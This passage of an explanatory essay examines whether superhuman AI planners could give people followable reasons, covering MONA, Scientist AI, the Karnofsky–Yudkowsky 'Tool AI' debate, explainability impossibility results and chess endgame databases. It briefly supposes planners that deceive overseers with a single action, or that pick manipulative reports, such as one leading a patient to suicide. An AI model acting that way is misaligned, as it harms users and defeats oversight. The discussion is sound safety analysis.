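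A planner trained with MONA could surpass people by consistently finding steps they would recognise as good but might not think of. It would have little chance to learn steps whose value nobody could see beforehand. Its steps would usually have reasons an overseer could accept, because training would rarely reinforce steps without them. MONA removes a reward for obscure strategies but doesn't guarantee that the planner won't use them, and it can't prevent the planner from deceiving the overseer with a single action.

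### Building from parts people understand

A more drastic option is to give up the single large network. *Cognitive Emulation*, which the AI company Conjecture published in February 2023, calls for AI that would be good at a game such as chess for the same reasons a human player is. Developers would copy the logic of human thinking, though not the brain itself, and build it from components they understand. Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Developers would minimize it and record where it remained, much as Rust programmers mark code where the language's usual memory protections don't apply. The company later described the approach as building AI from components and using language models sparingly.

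Readers asked how such systems could compete with ordinary deep learning, and complained that the proposal didn't explain how to build them. Conjecture had said it was withholding technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. It also conceded that its path would be slower, and drew a comparison with chess, where Deep Blue needed a great deal of specialised human work and was still much weaker than AlphaZero, a later program with a simpler design. But it argued that systems with human-level abilities would be enough to speed up safety research before anyone built something more dangerous.

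That may be a sensible plan, but it largely avoids the question of how a planner better than any human could explain itself, because Conjecture wanted to keep its systems within the human range. Even systems within that range might not be able to explain their reasoning. Conjecture noted that much human intuition would itself count as Magic, and a program that copied a grandmaster's feel for a position might be no better than the grandmaster at putting it into words.

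Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues set no such limit on ability. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they proposed a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without pursuing goals and might even help people build superintelligent systems safely. The latest version comes from LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works with true-or-false statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Its Predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true. For harder questions, an Explainer proposes other statements that bear on the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely those are to be true as well.

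Suppose a user asks whether A–C–D–E is the fastest route, and the system's data include a traffic bulletin about the bridge. The system stores the bulletin as "the bulletin announced that the bridge is closed", because the announcement is certain and the closure isn't. The Explainer then has to propose "the bridge is closed" as a possible reason for the announcement. Say the Predictor puts the chance of a closure at 90 per cent, and the chance that A–C–D–E is fastest at 95 per cent if the bridge is closed and 5 per cent if it is open. The answer is

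0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The user can see both the 86 per cent and the statement about the bridge that produced it. The full design works the same way but averages over several sampled statements.

The Predictor could serve as Karnofsky's `prediction_function`, though it is not a planner. Ordinary program code would generate possible actions, query the Predictor about their effects and reject the harmful ones. Developers would never adjust the Predictor based on what happened after people heard its answers, so training would not directly reward it for influencing them.

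The main objection is that a network may contain beliefs that never appear in its statements, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's statements have to improve the Predictor's accuracy during training. A rationale that merely sounded good would make the stated probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since some internal beliefs may be impossible to put into words.

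They argue that the system could still be safe, because hidden beliefs would cause serious harm only through many coordinated errors about what is harmful. Under their assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny and C to stay small, because nothing in the training directly rewards dangerous behaviour. Even if they are right, the result only limits harm, and the reasons a user sees could still be incomplete.

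The design also depends on unfinished work. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-rewriting step must achieve, but they give no finished algorithm for it. They also assume that the Predictor will learn to distinguish "X is true" from "people say X" in fields where it has few direct observations.

### What later evidence should show

If the argument from necessity is right, changing a model's written reasoning should change its plan, and do so more reliably on longer tasks. The argument would be weaker if models could complete very long plans just as well after researchers had deleted or scrambled that reasoning. Readable reasoning on a short task is little evidence either way, because a model could also produce it out of habit, without needing it to plan.

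The wider view also implies that planners can become more capable without becoming less readable. It would lose support if the strongest models' traces became less like ordinary language, or if latent reasoning gave developers clearly better plans. A convincing success for MONA would be a planner that outperformed its overseers on a realistic task, with approval coming from people or trained models instead of from a ready-made solution. If planners trained on approved steps performed far worse than those trained on results, readable planning might still be possible, but few developers would choose it.

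Readable steps should also help people predict, control and check what a system produces. MIRI suggested that an untrained observer who had seen the thoughts should be able to predict how the story would continue, and that changing a thought should change the story in a controllable way. A similar test for planners would mix flawed plans with sound ones. People who read the planner's steps should pick out the flawed plans more often than people who see only the plans.

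## The view that the most capable planners will not be explainable

A fixed printer and a planner that works in readable steps both depend on the planner having reasons people can follow. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* and the comments below it, Yudkowsky gave several arguments for doubting that a very capable planner would have such reasons. He presented these arguments together, but some could apply to a planner even if others did not.

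### A chess move and a protein

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched possible lines of play and scored the positions where they ended. In Yudkowsky's example, it recommends a pawn move and reports that every other move loses. A player who asks why receives a search tree of billions of move sequences, each ending in a position rated by a formula. The tree accurately records the search but is too long for a person to read, and even someone who read it all would find only ratings with no further reasons behind them.

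The example doesn't rule out a shorter reason. Another pawn move might simply trap a bishop, which any club player could see. One example can't settle the empirical question of how often a strong planner's choices have short reasons.

The difficulty is different in Yudkowsky's other example, in which a planning oracle reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. The reason could be short, perhaps that the protein folds into a shape that blocks something the tumour needs. But people can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold that way. A laboratory could test the claim by making the protein and measuring its shape, but people still wouldn't know why it folds as it does, and some plans can't be tested before they are carried out.

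### World models without fixed concepts

Yudkowsky's third argument answered Karnofsky's proposal to print the policy of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and adds up their predictions. Each program ends by predicting the next bit of sensory data, but nothing determines what its earlier steps refer to. One program might model the universe as atoms, another as quantum fields and another as "giant moving paperclips", and AIXI's final prediction could combine many such models.

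A programmer gave the planner for the five-junction map a state for each junction. An AIXI-like planner might predict the driver's arrival time perfectly without any single quantity that represented the bridge. A fixed printer would then have nothing to translate as "the bridge is closed".

One commenter thought AIXI was easier to inspect than Yudkowsky allowed. Programmers could sample and study the programs with the most weight. These would probably be obscure, because AIXI favours short programs, but programmers could reject any they didn't understand and try the next best. They could also read the predicted observations directly. If AIXI had received all of Wikipedia, it could produce likely future versions, which would describe many of a plan's effects in plain language. These would reveal little about the planner's reasoning, since an article might record that a disease had disappeared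 without explaining why the planner expected it to.

Yudkowsky said in a later comment that he was claiming only that AIXI couldn't do what Karnofsky wanted, not that every AI would share AIXI's difficulties. Karnofsky had chosen AIXI because it was precisely defined, not because he thought it a promising design. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore about one mathematical definition, and applies to trained neural networks only by analogy.

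### Which effects to mention

Karnofsky's printer would also answer questions of the form "What will be the plan's effect on X?" Yudkowsky objected that people who ask this want to know about the effects they care about. Suppose a plan would free up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A planner with no information that people value music may not list the loss as an effect. The designers could require it to report every change to a file, but then they would have to decide whether that included its own internal files. Every action has an enormous number of consequences, so the planner could not list them all.

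This argument applies no matter how capable the planner is. A planner for arbitrary problems would have to choose for itself which effects to report, just as it would have to choose what to display, and choosing well would require a lot of information about what people value. Users could ask directly about their music, but only if they thought it might be at risk.

### Asking for plans people can understand

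Yudkowsky imagined that after having to take a dozen answers on faith, users would want to change the planner's objective to require understandable plans. He thought this would cause new problems, and adapted an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur.

A patient asks a planner for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner predicts how the patient will react to each possible answer. One answer is that there is no cure, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The planner predicts that the patient will lose hope on reading this and commit suicide. In that case the report is true, the patient has understood it correctly, and the disease is gone at no cost. The answer does well on everything the designers asked for, even though the patient might have lived without reading it.

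The obvious repairs have faults of their own.

| What the planner tries to maximise | A report that could score well |
|---|---|
| The accuracy of the user's beliefs about what will happen | A prediction that comes true because the user believes it |
| The goodness of the outcome, by the planner's measure | A falsehood that leads the user to bring that outcome about |
| The user's happiness | A persuasive case for taking drugs |

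Yudkowsky's example is a thought experiment about planners that choose words by their predicted effect, which Karnofsky meant his fixed printer to avoid. Yudkowsky did not say that any particular failure was certain.

A milder problem, which involves no manipulation, is that a planner rewarded for being understood may pick a worse plan because it is easier to explain. For example, it might send the driver along the familiar 14-minute route because the 12-minute one would require an explanation about the bridge.

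### A fixed planner that invents new methods

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue that running the human method of prediction on faster hardware, as Karnofsky had hoped to do, would not be enough. Anyone can calculate exactly what a turn of the cube does, so the world model is perfect. But we lack a perfect measure of how far one position is from another, the quantity that A* estimates with *h*. According to Yudkowsky, proving that some position needs at least 20 moves took 15 years, and producing a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer took another 15. In 2012 nobody could yet compute the shortest solution for every position.

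No human brain finds 20-move solutions by ordinary planning. People found them by studying the puzzle's structure and writing a program that works quite differently from a brain. Yudkowsky concluded that a planning oracle able to improve on such results would have to do original computer science and write its own code. The oracle wouldn't need to modify itself to do this, just as people didn't need to modify themselves to invent the calculator.

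A fixed planner can therefore still use new methods. If the oracle writes a new program and takes its plan from that program's output, a printer built for the oracle may be of no use on the new code. Language models with fixed parameters now routinely write and run programs during tasks, which supports this part of the argument.

The cube example also gives some reason for hope. The researchers who wrote the solver understood their method and could teach it to others, even though they might not have been able to explain briefly why a particular solution begins with a particular turn. An oracle that invented algorithms in a similar way might be able to explain them, even if it couldn't explain every step they produced.

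### Interfaces and the Netflix Prize

Karnofsky replied that developers routinely build interfaces to calculations nobody could read in raw form, and he saw no reason why this would stop working for more general AI. In his experience, developers preferred to inspect a program through an interface and improve it by trial and error, which he thought was faster and safer than trying to prove in advance that it would work as intended.

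Yudkowsky answered with the example of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how viewers would rate films. The winning entry blended 107 different algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to find out why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky suspected that the winners had good interfaces for seeing why their system made its recommendations, and had used them to improve it. Neither offered evidence about what tools the winners had.

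They may have had different kinds of explanation in mind. An interface could show how much each of the 107 algorithms added to a predicted rating, which would help an engineer hunting for errors but wouldn't tell a viewer what was good about the film.

A large number of items can be hard to follow even when each one is simple. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person can understand any single allocation of memory by an operating system, but the allocations happen too fast for anyone to follow more than a tiny fraction of them. To see only the significant ones, people would need another program to decide which were significant.

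Yudkowsky thought explanation might still be possible. He wrote that it was "not unthinkable" to have a superhuman oracle that did not modify itself and had interpretable thoughts, or one whose thoughts could be translated without any algorithm that reasoned about what people would understand. Either would "at the least be hard", and impossible with AIXI. His own plans for a safe AI included keeping parts of it understandable to its programmers, partly by choosing algorithms with comprehensible reasons for their outputs and slowing the system down so that people could monitor it. He guessed that this might account for 30 per cent of the total difficulty.

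### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky later named some of these ideas on Arbital. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) called an agent uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might do. The novice will find its moves hard to predict but may still understand them afterwards.

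A stronger version of the idea bears more directly on explanation. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that people don't and can use them to form strategies that people wouldn't recognise as good. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person from the tenth century who wants to cool a house. That person could think of diverting a stream through the living room, or would see the point if someone else suggested it. But if shown an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would see a pointless machine, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

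This analogy supports only a limited conclusion because, by definition, the person fails to see the plan's value without being told further facts. Someone could supply those facts. An explanation of an air conditioner is long because it includes some physics, but schools now teach that physics to teenagers. Arbital leaves open whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to people, even people who had seen those powers at work, as nobody can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

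Whether a planner can explain its reasoning may also depend on the subject. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, so a planner might discover much about it that people would not recognise. Chemistry is much better understood, and people can be fairly confident that no planner, however capable, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

### Forecasts about neural networks

In 2022 Yudkowsky applied the view to neural networks in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He wrote that nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers that make up such a network. He expected that even if people could see past the numbers in a network such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they would find thoughts built from concepts unlike human ones. He also doubted that imitating written human reasoning could produce a system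 that was both powerful and readable, because words show only part of how people think.

He argued that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain. This claim is too strong for closed problems. A driver can verify a shortest route with the certificate described earlier, even if the planner is much better at finding routes. The claim is more plausible for plans that affect the whole world, where "all the effects" includes consequences nobody has thought of.

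These are forecasts. Yudkowsky predicted that developers would not solve the difficulties in time and would have no second chance after a fatal mistake. He wrote that he was not claiming that any of them were impossible to solve in principle, and he thought that a textbook from a hundred years in the future might let people build a safe superintelligence in six months.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that understanding the inside of neural networks looked hard and that many people were too optimistic about it. But he thought Yudkowsky's near-certainty came from general intuitions and little knowledge of the field.

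Christiano found it very unclear whether AI systems would be alien. They might learn much of how to think by predicting humans, and might do science through reasoning and inquiry that human scientists would recognise. They could also transform the world by being fast and cheap, well before they needed to understand much that people don't. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive when AI first became transformative. He also thought people could check such systems' work, since checking is usually easier than inventing.

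Christiano stated most of these disagreements without arguing for them, so the exchange is better evidence of how much informed people differ than of who is right. He also conceded that human-style scientific reasoning, even when automated, may be much less efficient than training opaque models of the world. In that case, even AI systems that are trying to help people do science might inevitably understand things that people don't.

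### Attempts at proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made the boldest claims. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he gave several arguments for two impossibility results. The first, unexplainability, is that no explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human can completely understand a completely accurate explanation of certain decisions.

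One argument for this view concerns a neural network that approves mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and the network's weights would be useless to the applicant, while mentioning only the top two would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed to the decision. The argument holds for complete explanations, but a rejected applicant may only want to know what would have changed the decision. "You would have been accepted with a slightly higher income" could be exactly right, and the lender could confirm it by running the network again with the higher income.

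Another argument is that explaining a plan is like compressing a file without losing information. There are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten them all. This is true of arbitrary strings, but good plans are not arbitrary. For example, a route may be best because one bridge is closed.

Yampolskiy also treated decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as their proofs. Gödel showed that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system, and Yampolskiy inferred that some decisions have no explanation. This follows only if some of a planner's decisions correspond to unprovable statements, and he acknowledged that translating decisions into conjectures might not preserve their meaning.

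He also predicted a barrier to explaining concepts that would require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever tested that high. This forecast rests on an analogy with adults who simplify things for children. But the analogy also suggests that simplified explanations can work, because a five-year-old who hears that a seed and an egg join together has learned something incomplete but roughly right.

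Two years later, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) marked both claims as not proven in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, and noted that the claims depend on treating an explanation as a proof. The survey lists a related result by Arthur Charlesworth as proven. Charlesworth's result is that an agent cannot comprehend itself, where comprehending a system means producing correct proofs about it. This has little bearing on whether people could follow a planner's reasons for one plan.

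Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, did prove a theorem. According to it, four things can't all be true together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that a computer could recover from the explanation the probability of every possible output. Leaving out some small terms, the theorem states that for an input *x* and a correct output *y*,

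length of the explanation − log Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x).

Q(y|x) is the probability the AI gives to the correct output, so the second term, −log Q(y|x), is small when the AI performs well. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns *x* into *y*. The inequality holds because a computer can use the explanation to calculate the AI's probabilities, and then needs only about −log Q(y|x) more bits to pick out *y*. The explanation and those extra bits together form a program that turns *x* into *y*, so their combined length can't be less than C(y|x). If C(y|x) is 800,000 bits and −log Q(y|x) is 100,000, the explanation needs about 700,000 bits, or 100,000 characters of plain text.

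The theorem is less discouraging for planners than it sounds. The shortest program for a plan is never much longer than the plan itself, so the theorem never implies that an explanation must be much longer than the plan. If a planner always answers a certain request with A–C–D–E, then "it answers A–C–D–E" is completely faithful by this definition, though it gives no reason for the plan.

Suzuki and Wang point out that the output can include a system's internal states, which would include its search. But a far shorter program generated Deep Blue's billions of positions, and that program would count as a faithful explanation of them. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the theorem ignores how long a program takes to run. It also covers only completely faithful explanations, and they recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

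*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) similarly shows that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some outputs. This is close to true by definition, because an explanation that was right about every output would be another version of the model. Someone who asks about one plan doesn't need an explanation that covers every output. No proof so far shows that a superhuman planner's good plans must lack reasons people can follow, and the case for expecting them to lack such reasons rests on the examples, analogies and forecasts.

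### Six points of fact

The three views part on these points:

1. Karnofsky assumed that good plans have reasons short enough for an interface to display, while Yudkowsky expected some to depend on calculations as unwieldy as Deep Blue's.
2. Supporters of readable reasoning need planners to use concepts that people have or could learn, and Yudkowsky expects the concepts of the strongest planners to be alien.
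3. Karnofsky thought a fixed procedure could explain plans to anyone, while Yudkowsky suspected that complicated explanations have to be fitted to the listener.
4. Overseers who read a planner's reasoning depend on the stated reasons being the ones that produced the plan, which critics doubt.
5. Readable planning can last only if planners can become more capable without their reasoning becoming harder to read.
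6. Karnofsky and Christiano expected people to be able to check plans they could not have made, and Yudkowsky expected them to fail where the stakes were highest.

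## Whether good plans have reasons short enough to state

The length of a plan, or of the search behind it, doesn't determine the length of its reason, though Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example makes them easy to confuse. A very long plan can have a reason that fits in three lines, and justifying a single move can require a proof too long for anyone to read.

### A long plan with a short reason

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, *n* discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must transfer them all to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One rule works for any number of discs:

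1. Move the *n* − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disc to the target peg.
3. Move the *n* − 1 smaller discs on top of it.

The first and third lines are the same puzzle with one fewer disc, so the solver applies the rule again until only one disc has to move.

The rule also contains the reason why no plan is shorter. The largest disc can't move until all the others are out of its way on one peg, and afterwards they all have to come back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

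T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2^n − 1.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs has about 18 quintillion moves. At one move per second it would take some 585 billion years, but a listener can understand the whole plan in a few minutes.

Individual moves have short reasons too. With three discs, the smallest disc first goes to the target peg, which looks odd because it will have to leave again. It goes there so that the middle disc can reach the spare peg, which lets the largest disc reach the target. Such a chain of reasons never has more links than there are discs, so no move in the 64-disc plan needs more than 64 links.

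### A short plan with a long proof

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so eight half-moves (four by each side) give 35^8, or roughly 2 × 10^12, possible lines of play.

A proof that one side can force a win within those eight half-moves needs only one move for the winner at each turn, but it must cover every reply the loser could make. That leaves 35^4, or about 1.5 million, lines. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would finish in about 17 months. If the planner also reports that every other first move loses, as Deep Blue did in Yudkowsky's example, the proof must refute 34 alternatives, which adds almost as many lines.

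People don't have to go through a chess opponent's replies one by one, because they have concepts that cover many replies at once. Suppose a black king stands on its back row behind three of its own pawns, and White moves a rook to that row. The king can't escape, because the rook attacks the row and the pawns block the way forward. If no black piece can capture the rook or get in between, it is checkmate, wherever the other pieces are.

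The same concept shortens the analysis before the rook arrives. Every black move that does nothing about the back row loses to the same rook move, so one sentence covers them all. Suppose it covers 33 of the 35 replies at each turn and the other two need separate treatment. The proof then shrinks from 1.5 million lines to 31, about as many as a chess book prints for one difficult position. The saving depends on the position, and no concept would help if each of the 35 replies failed for a different reason.

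### What complexity theory implies

Automated planners often work with problems written in a notation called STRIPS. A state is a set of facts, and each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and facts that it makes true or false. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. A problem in this class is complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it.

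The shortest plan for a STRIPS problem can also be exponentially long. For example, a row of 30 switches might have one action per switch, which turns that switch on and all the switches to its right off. The action works only if the switch is off and every switch to its right is on. Getting from all off to all on takes more than a billion actions. The plan again has a short explanation, because each action adds one to the binary number that the switches represent. Exponential length therefore doesn't by itself prevent a plan from being explained.

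If every solvable STRIPS problem had a short reason, in any form, from which a computer could quickly confirm that a plan exists, STRIPS planning would belong to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Because STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete, NP would then equal PSPACE. Complexity theorists generally expect the two classes to differ. If they do, some solvable planning problems have no such reason, however ingenious the explainer, although a debate between two programs might still let a person check the answer.

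But this result is about the worst cases, and many planning problems are much easier. If no action in a delivery problem undoes a useful fact or needs a fact to be false, a computer can quickly decide whether a plan exists by applying every available action until no new facts become true. And when a plan is short, anyone with the world model can follow it and see that it reaches the goal. But there may still be no short proof that no better plan exists.

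If the complexity classes differ, no efficient program could solve all of the worst cases, so those cases limit planners as well as explainers. A planner that does well in practice must be exploiting some regularity in its problems. This is weak evidence that its plans can be explained, because a program can exploit a regularity that nobody has described.

### Perfect play without reasons

Chess endings with only a few pieces offer a direct test, because computers have solved them completely. A program builds an endgame database backwards. It marks every checkmate, then every position from which the attacker can move to a marked position, then every position where all the defender's moves lead to marked ones, and so on. It also records the number of moves to the win from each position. To play perfectly, the attacker always moves to the position with the lowest number.

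These numbers work like the times beside the junctions on the five-junction map. A program can check each one against its neighbours, so the database is a certificate of its own correctness. But the only explanation it contains for a move is a comparison such as 40 being less than 41.

ChessBase's *How God plays chess* recalls a parable by Ken Thompson, the computer scientist who built many of the early endgame databases, in which God computes the ending with all 32 pieces. That database would be a perfect planner for the whole of chess, but it would contain no more explanation of its moves than the smaller ones do.

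In 1977, at a conference in Toronto, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to win with king and queen against king and rook. Masters can ordinarily win this ending against any human opponent, but neither man could beat the defence played by Thompson's database, which had only about 4 million entries. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes an account by Donald Michie, a founder of artificial intelligence research in Britain, who said that the two masters naturally wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but neither the program nor its author could tell them.

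The American grandmaster Walter Browne later took up the same challenge and also failed. After some weeks of study, he tried again and won the rook on the fiftieth move, from a position that the database could win in 31. So a person could learn and use some ideas for winning, though these didn't reproduce the perfect plan.

Larger databases contain much longer wins. In the early 1990s Lewis Stiller found a six-piece win that takes 243 moves. A seven-piece database that researchers in Moscow completed in 2012 includes a forced mate in 549. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, who published some of Stiller's wins, thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner.

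### An expert against the oracle

The best-documented attempt to learn from a database concerned two bishops against a knight. Chess books had treated this ending as a draw because Kling and Horwitz had published a defensive set-up in 1851, with the knight beside a corner square and the king close by. In 1983 Thompson computed all the roughly 250 million positions and found that the bishops nearly always win, though capturing the knight can take them 66 moves.

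John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG* and had suggested the computation, divided one of the longest wins into five phases.

| Phase | Moves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 12 | White frees a trapped king or bishop |
| 2 | about 14 | Black retreats from the centre into the Kling and Horwitz set-up |
| 3 | about 8 | White reaches one of four positions that drive the black king out for good |
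| 4 | over 20 | Black repeatedly comes close to rebuilding the set-up in another corner |
| 5 | about 12 | Black loses the knight |

Four of these phases have an aim that a club player could keep in mind. The exception is the fourth phase, which is the longest and which Roycroft wrote was marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery". It takes up nearly a third of the win, and even an expert like Roycroft described what happened in it without explaining how White brought it about.

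Roycroft was a good subject for an experiment because he had already learned the ending of rook against knight so well that he played it without error when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him against a database. In October 1984 he set out to learn two bishops against knight. At first he had only a dozen sample lines from the database, but later he had unlimited access to it and could look up all the best moves and the number of moves remaining for any position. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) reported in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that he at least partly mastered the ending but couldn't master all of it.

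As a harder task, Roycroft and the Michies then sent 13 chess masters and analysts a 71-move win with a queen against two bishops and asked them to describe its main features, perhaps as phases. Only three replied, and all three asked to remain anonymous.

The three masters disagreed about whether the win had phases and where they began. One saw none, though he noticed that the queen often moved far from the black pieces to control important squares. Another divided the win at moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a sheepdog driving the black pieces into a pen. The third divided it at moves 5, 24 and 60. If the phases were part of the plan itself, two strong players should have found roughly the same ones.

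The third master doubted the phases he described, asking, "are they really there?" He recognised every manoeuvre he had noted, such as pinning a bishop or attacking from a new direction, but could see no pattern that would tell a player which to use next, and he suspected that none existed. He also admitted that the computer might be using manoeuvres he had missed because they were new.

The three replies show that even experts who already know all the usual tactics can see perfect moves without understanding the reasons for them. But the replies cover a single line of play, so they can't show that the ending has no short explanation. People rarely work out a rule from one example, and the masters had little chance to look up what would have happened after other moves.

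### Michie's human window

Michie thought the fault lay in how programs stored their knowledge, and in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1982) he set out the idea of a *human window*. A program can play a chess ending perfectly by storing the answer to every position in a table, or by storing only the rules and calculating everything else by search. A range of programs between these extremes are just as correct, and use less memory than the table and less calculation than the search.

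According to van Emden and Vellino, people can't use either extreme. Anyone could follow a printed copy of Thompson's table, but nobody would see the point of the moves. The pure search is easy to understand, since it contains only the rules and the fact that what is good for one side is bad for the other, but nobody could carry it out by hand. The human window is the part of the range between them where people can both understand a program and carry it out. A program there might divide queen against rook into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, and calculate only far enough to complete the current stage.

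Michie's concern went well beyond chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to override the computer if it seemed about to fail. The operators couldn't make sense of how the mill behaved. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working better than they could have run it, and after they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have.

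In 1983 Michie and Kopec wrote a report for the European Commission, *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*, about the dangers of such mismatches and possible remedies. They favoured building programs around concepts that the people in charge of them already use. Kopec had studied the subject under Michie at Edinburgh. His thesis there was called *Human and Machine Representations of Knowledge*, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki.

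This may be good advice for a steel mill, but it assumes that the problem has a human window. Van Emden and Vellino offer an economic reason to expect one. Because memory and calculation both cost money, the cheapest computer able to play an ending would run a program from somewhere in the middle of the range, where programs use concepts. However, they concede that any computer now on sale can hold the whole queen-against-rook table, so the saving has disappeared for small endings. The saving remains for the full game, but there a program can save memory with a trained neural network, whose compact features may have no names in any human language.

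Michie thought some problems might have no concepts that people could find unaided, and called these problems ultra-complex. He hoped machines would invent the missing concepts and teach them to people. At the Turing Institute in Glasgow, Stephen Muggleton wrote a program called CIGOL that looked for ways to shorten a list of examples. Its first trial concerned which arrangements of two kings and a rook are illegal with White to move. About a third of the 64^3 = 262,144 arrangements are illegal, for three reasons: two pieces share a square, the kings stand next to each other, or the black king is already in check.

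CIGOL received only the squares the pieces occupied. From two examples with touching kings, it first proposed a rule that was too broad, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation, provisionally called p39, that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. When prompted for a better name, the user typed "adjacent".

That exchange shows that a program searching for brevity can arrive at a concept a person recognises. But Michie and Hayes-Michie had deliberately started with an easy case, and people had the concept of adjacency long before CIGOL. A much harder test would be a concept that nobody has yet, like those researchers later took from AlphaZero and tried to teach to grandmasters.

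### Rules from the databases

John Nunn, one of the 13 masters on the Michies' list, provided the best evidence that databases can yield short reasons. Nunn is a grandmaster and a former mathematics lecturer at Oxford. Between 1992 and 1995 he published three books, on rook endings, pawnless endings and minor-piece endings, that drew on more than twenty of Thompson's databases. He used them to find the positions that determine the result, especially those in which either side would be worse off if it had to move, and worked out methods and exceptions that a player could remember. He ended the third book confident that such explanations would keep improving.

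Nunn's books are evidence that perfect play doesn't have to remain a mystery, since the databases he started from contained no concepts. They support Karnofsky less directly, because he wanted a fixed program to print the reasons, and here a world-class player worked them out over several years, for endings with at most five pieces. Nunn's methods are also for winning games, which doesn't require explaining why the database ranks one winning move above another.

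The anonymous master who doubted his own phases made the same distinction. He wrote that a player doesn't need the shortest win, only an organised procedure that works. This considerably lowers the standard for an explanation. "The queen drives the king to the edge" can be a good reason for a plan that wins in 50 moves, even if nobody can say why the perfect plan takes 31.

Whether a player can win with slower methods he can explain depends on how many moves he can spare. Under the rules of chess, a defender can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Browne just met this limit, taking 50 moves to win the rook where the database needed 31, the most it ever needs. With two bishops against a knight, many wins take the database more than 31 moves. A player whose methods were slower by the same proportion would exceed the limit in each of those, and could win only by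 following moves he couldn't explain.

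## Whether people can learn the concepts a stronger planner uses

"Every other move allows mate on the back row" is a short explanation only if the listener knows what a back-row mate is. A beginner would have to learn the idea first, perhaps from a dozen examples. A planner that is better than any human may rely on ideas that nobody has learned yet, and nobody would understand a short explanation that used them. Yudkowsky expected the strongest planners to have alien concepts, while Christiano thought it was unclear whether they would. Their disagreement is about how much a strong planner's concepts overlap with human ones, and whether people can learn the rest.

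### Why different learners might share concepts

The best-known argument for a large overlap comes from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. His *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) proposed that for many things in the physical world, a short summary captures everything about them that matters far away. A bridge contains an astronomical number of atoms, but almost everyone in the city cares only whether it is open and how long it takes to cross. The hypothesis holds that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at similar ones because they can't keep track of every atom. Any planner that people can build has to economise in this way, unlike AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and whose world models might contain nothing that stands for a bridge.

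However, which summary is useful depends on what someone wants to predict. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) raised this point in a conversation with Wentworth, using the example of pressure. An engineer can use pressure to predict what a gas will do to a piston, but it is useless to someone who has to follow a single molecule. A planner that designs proteins might likewise need summaries that people have never needed.

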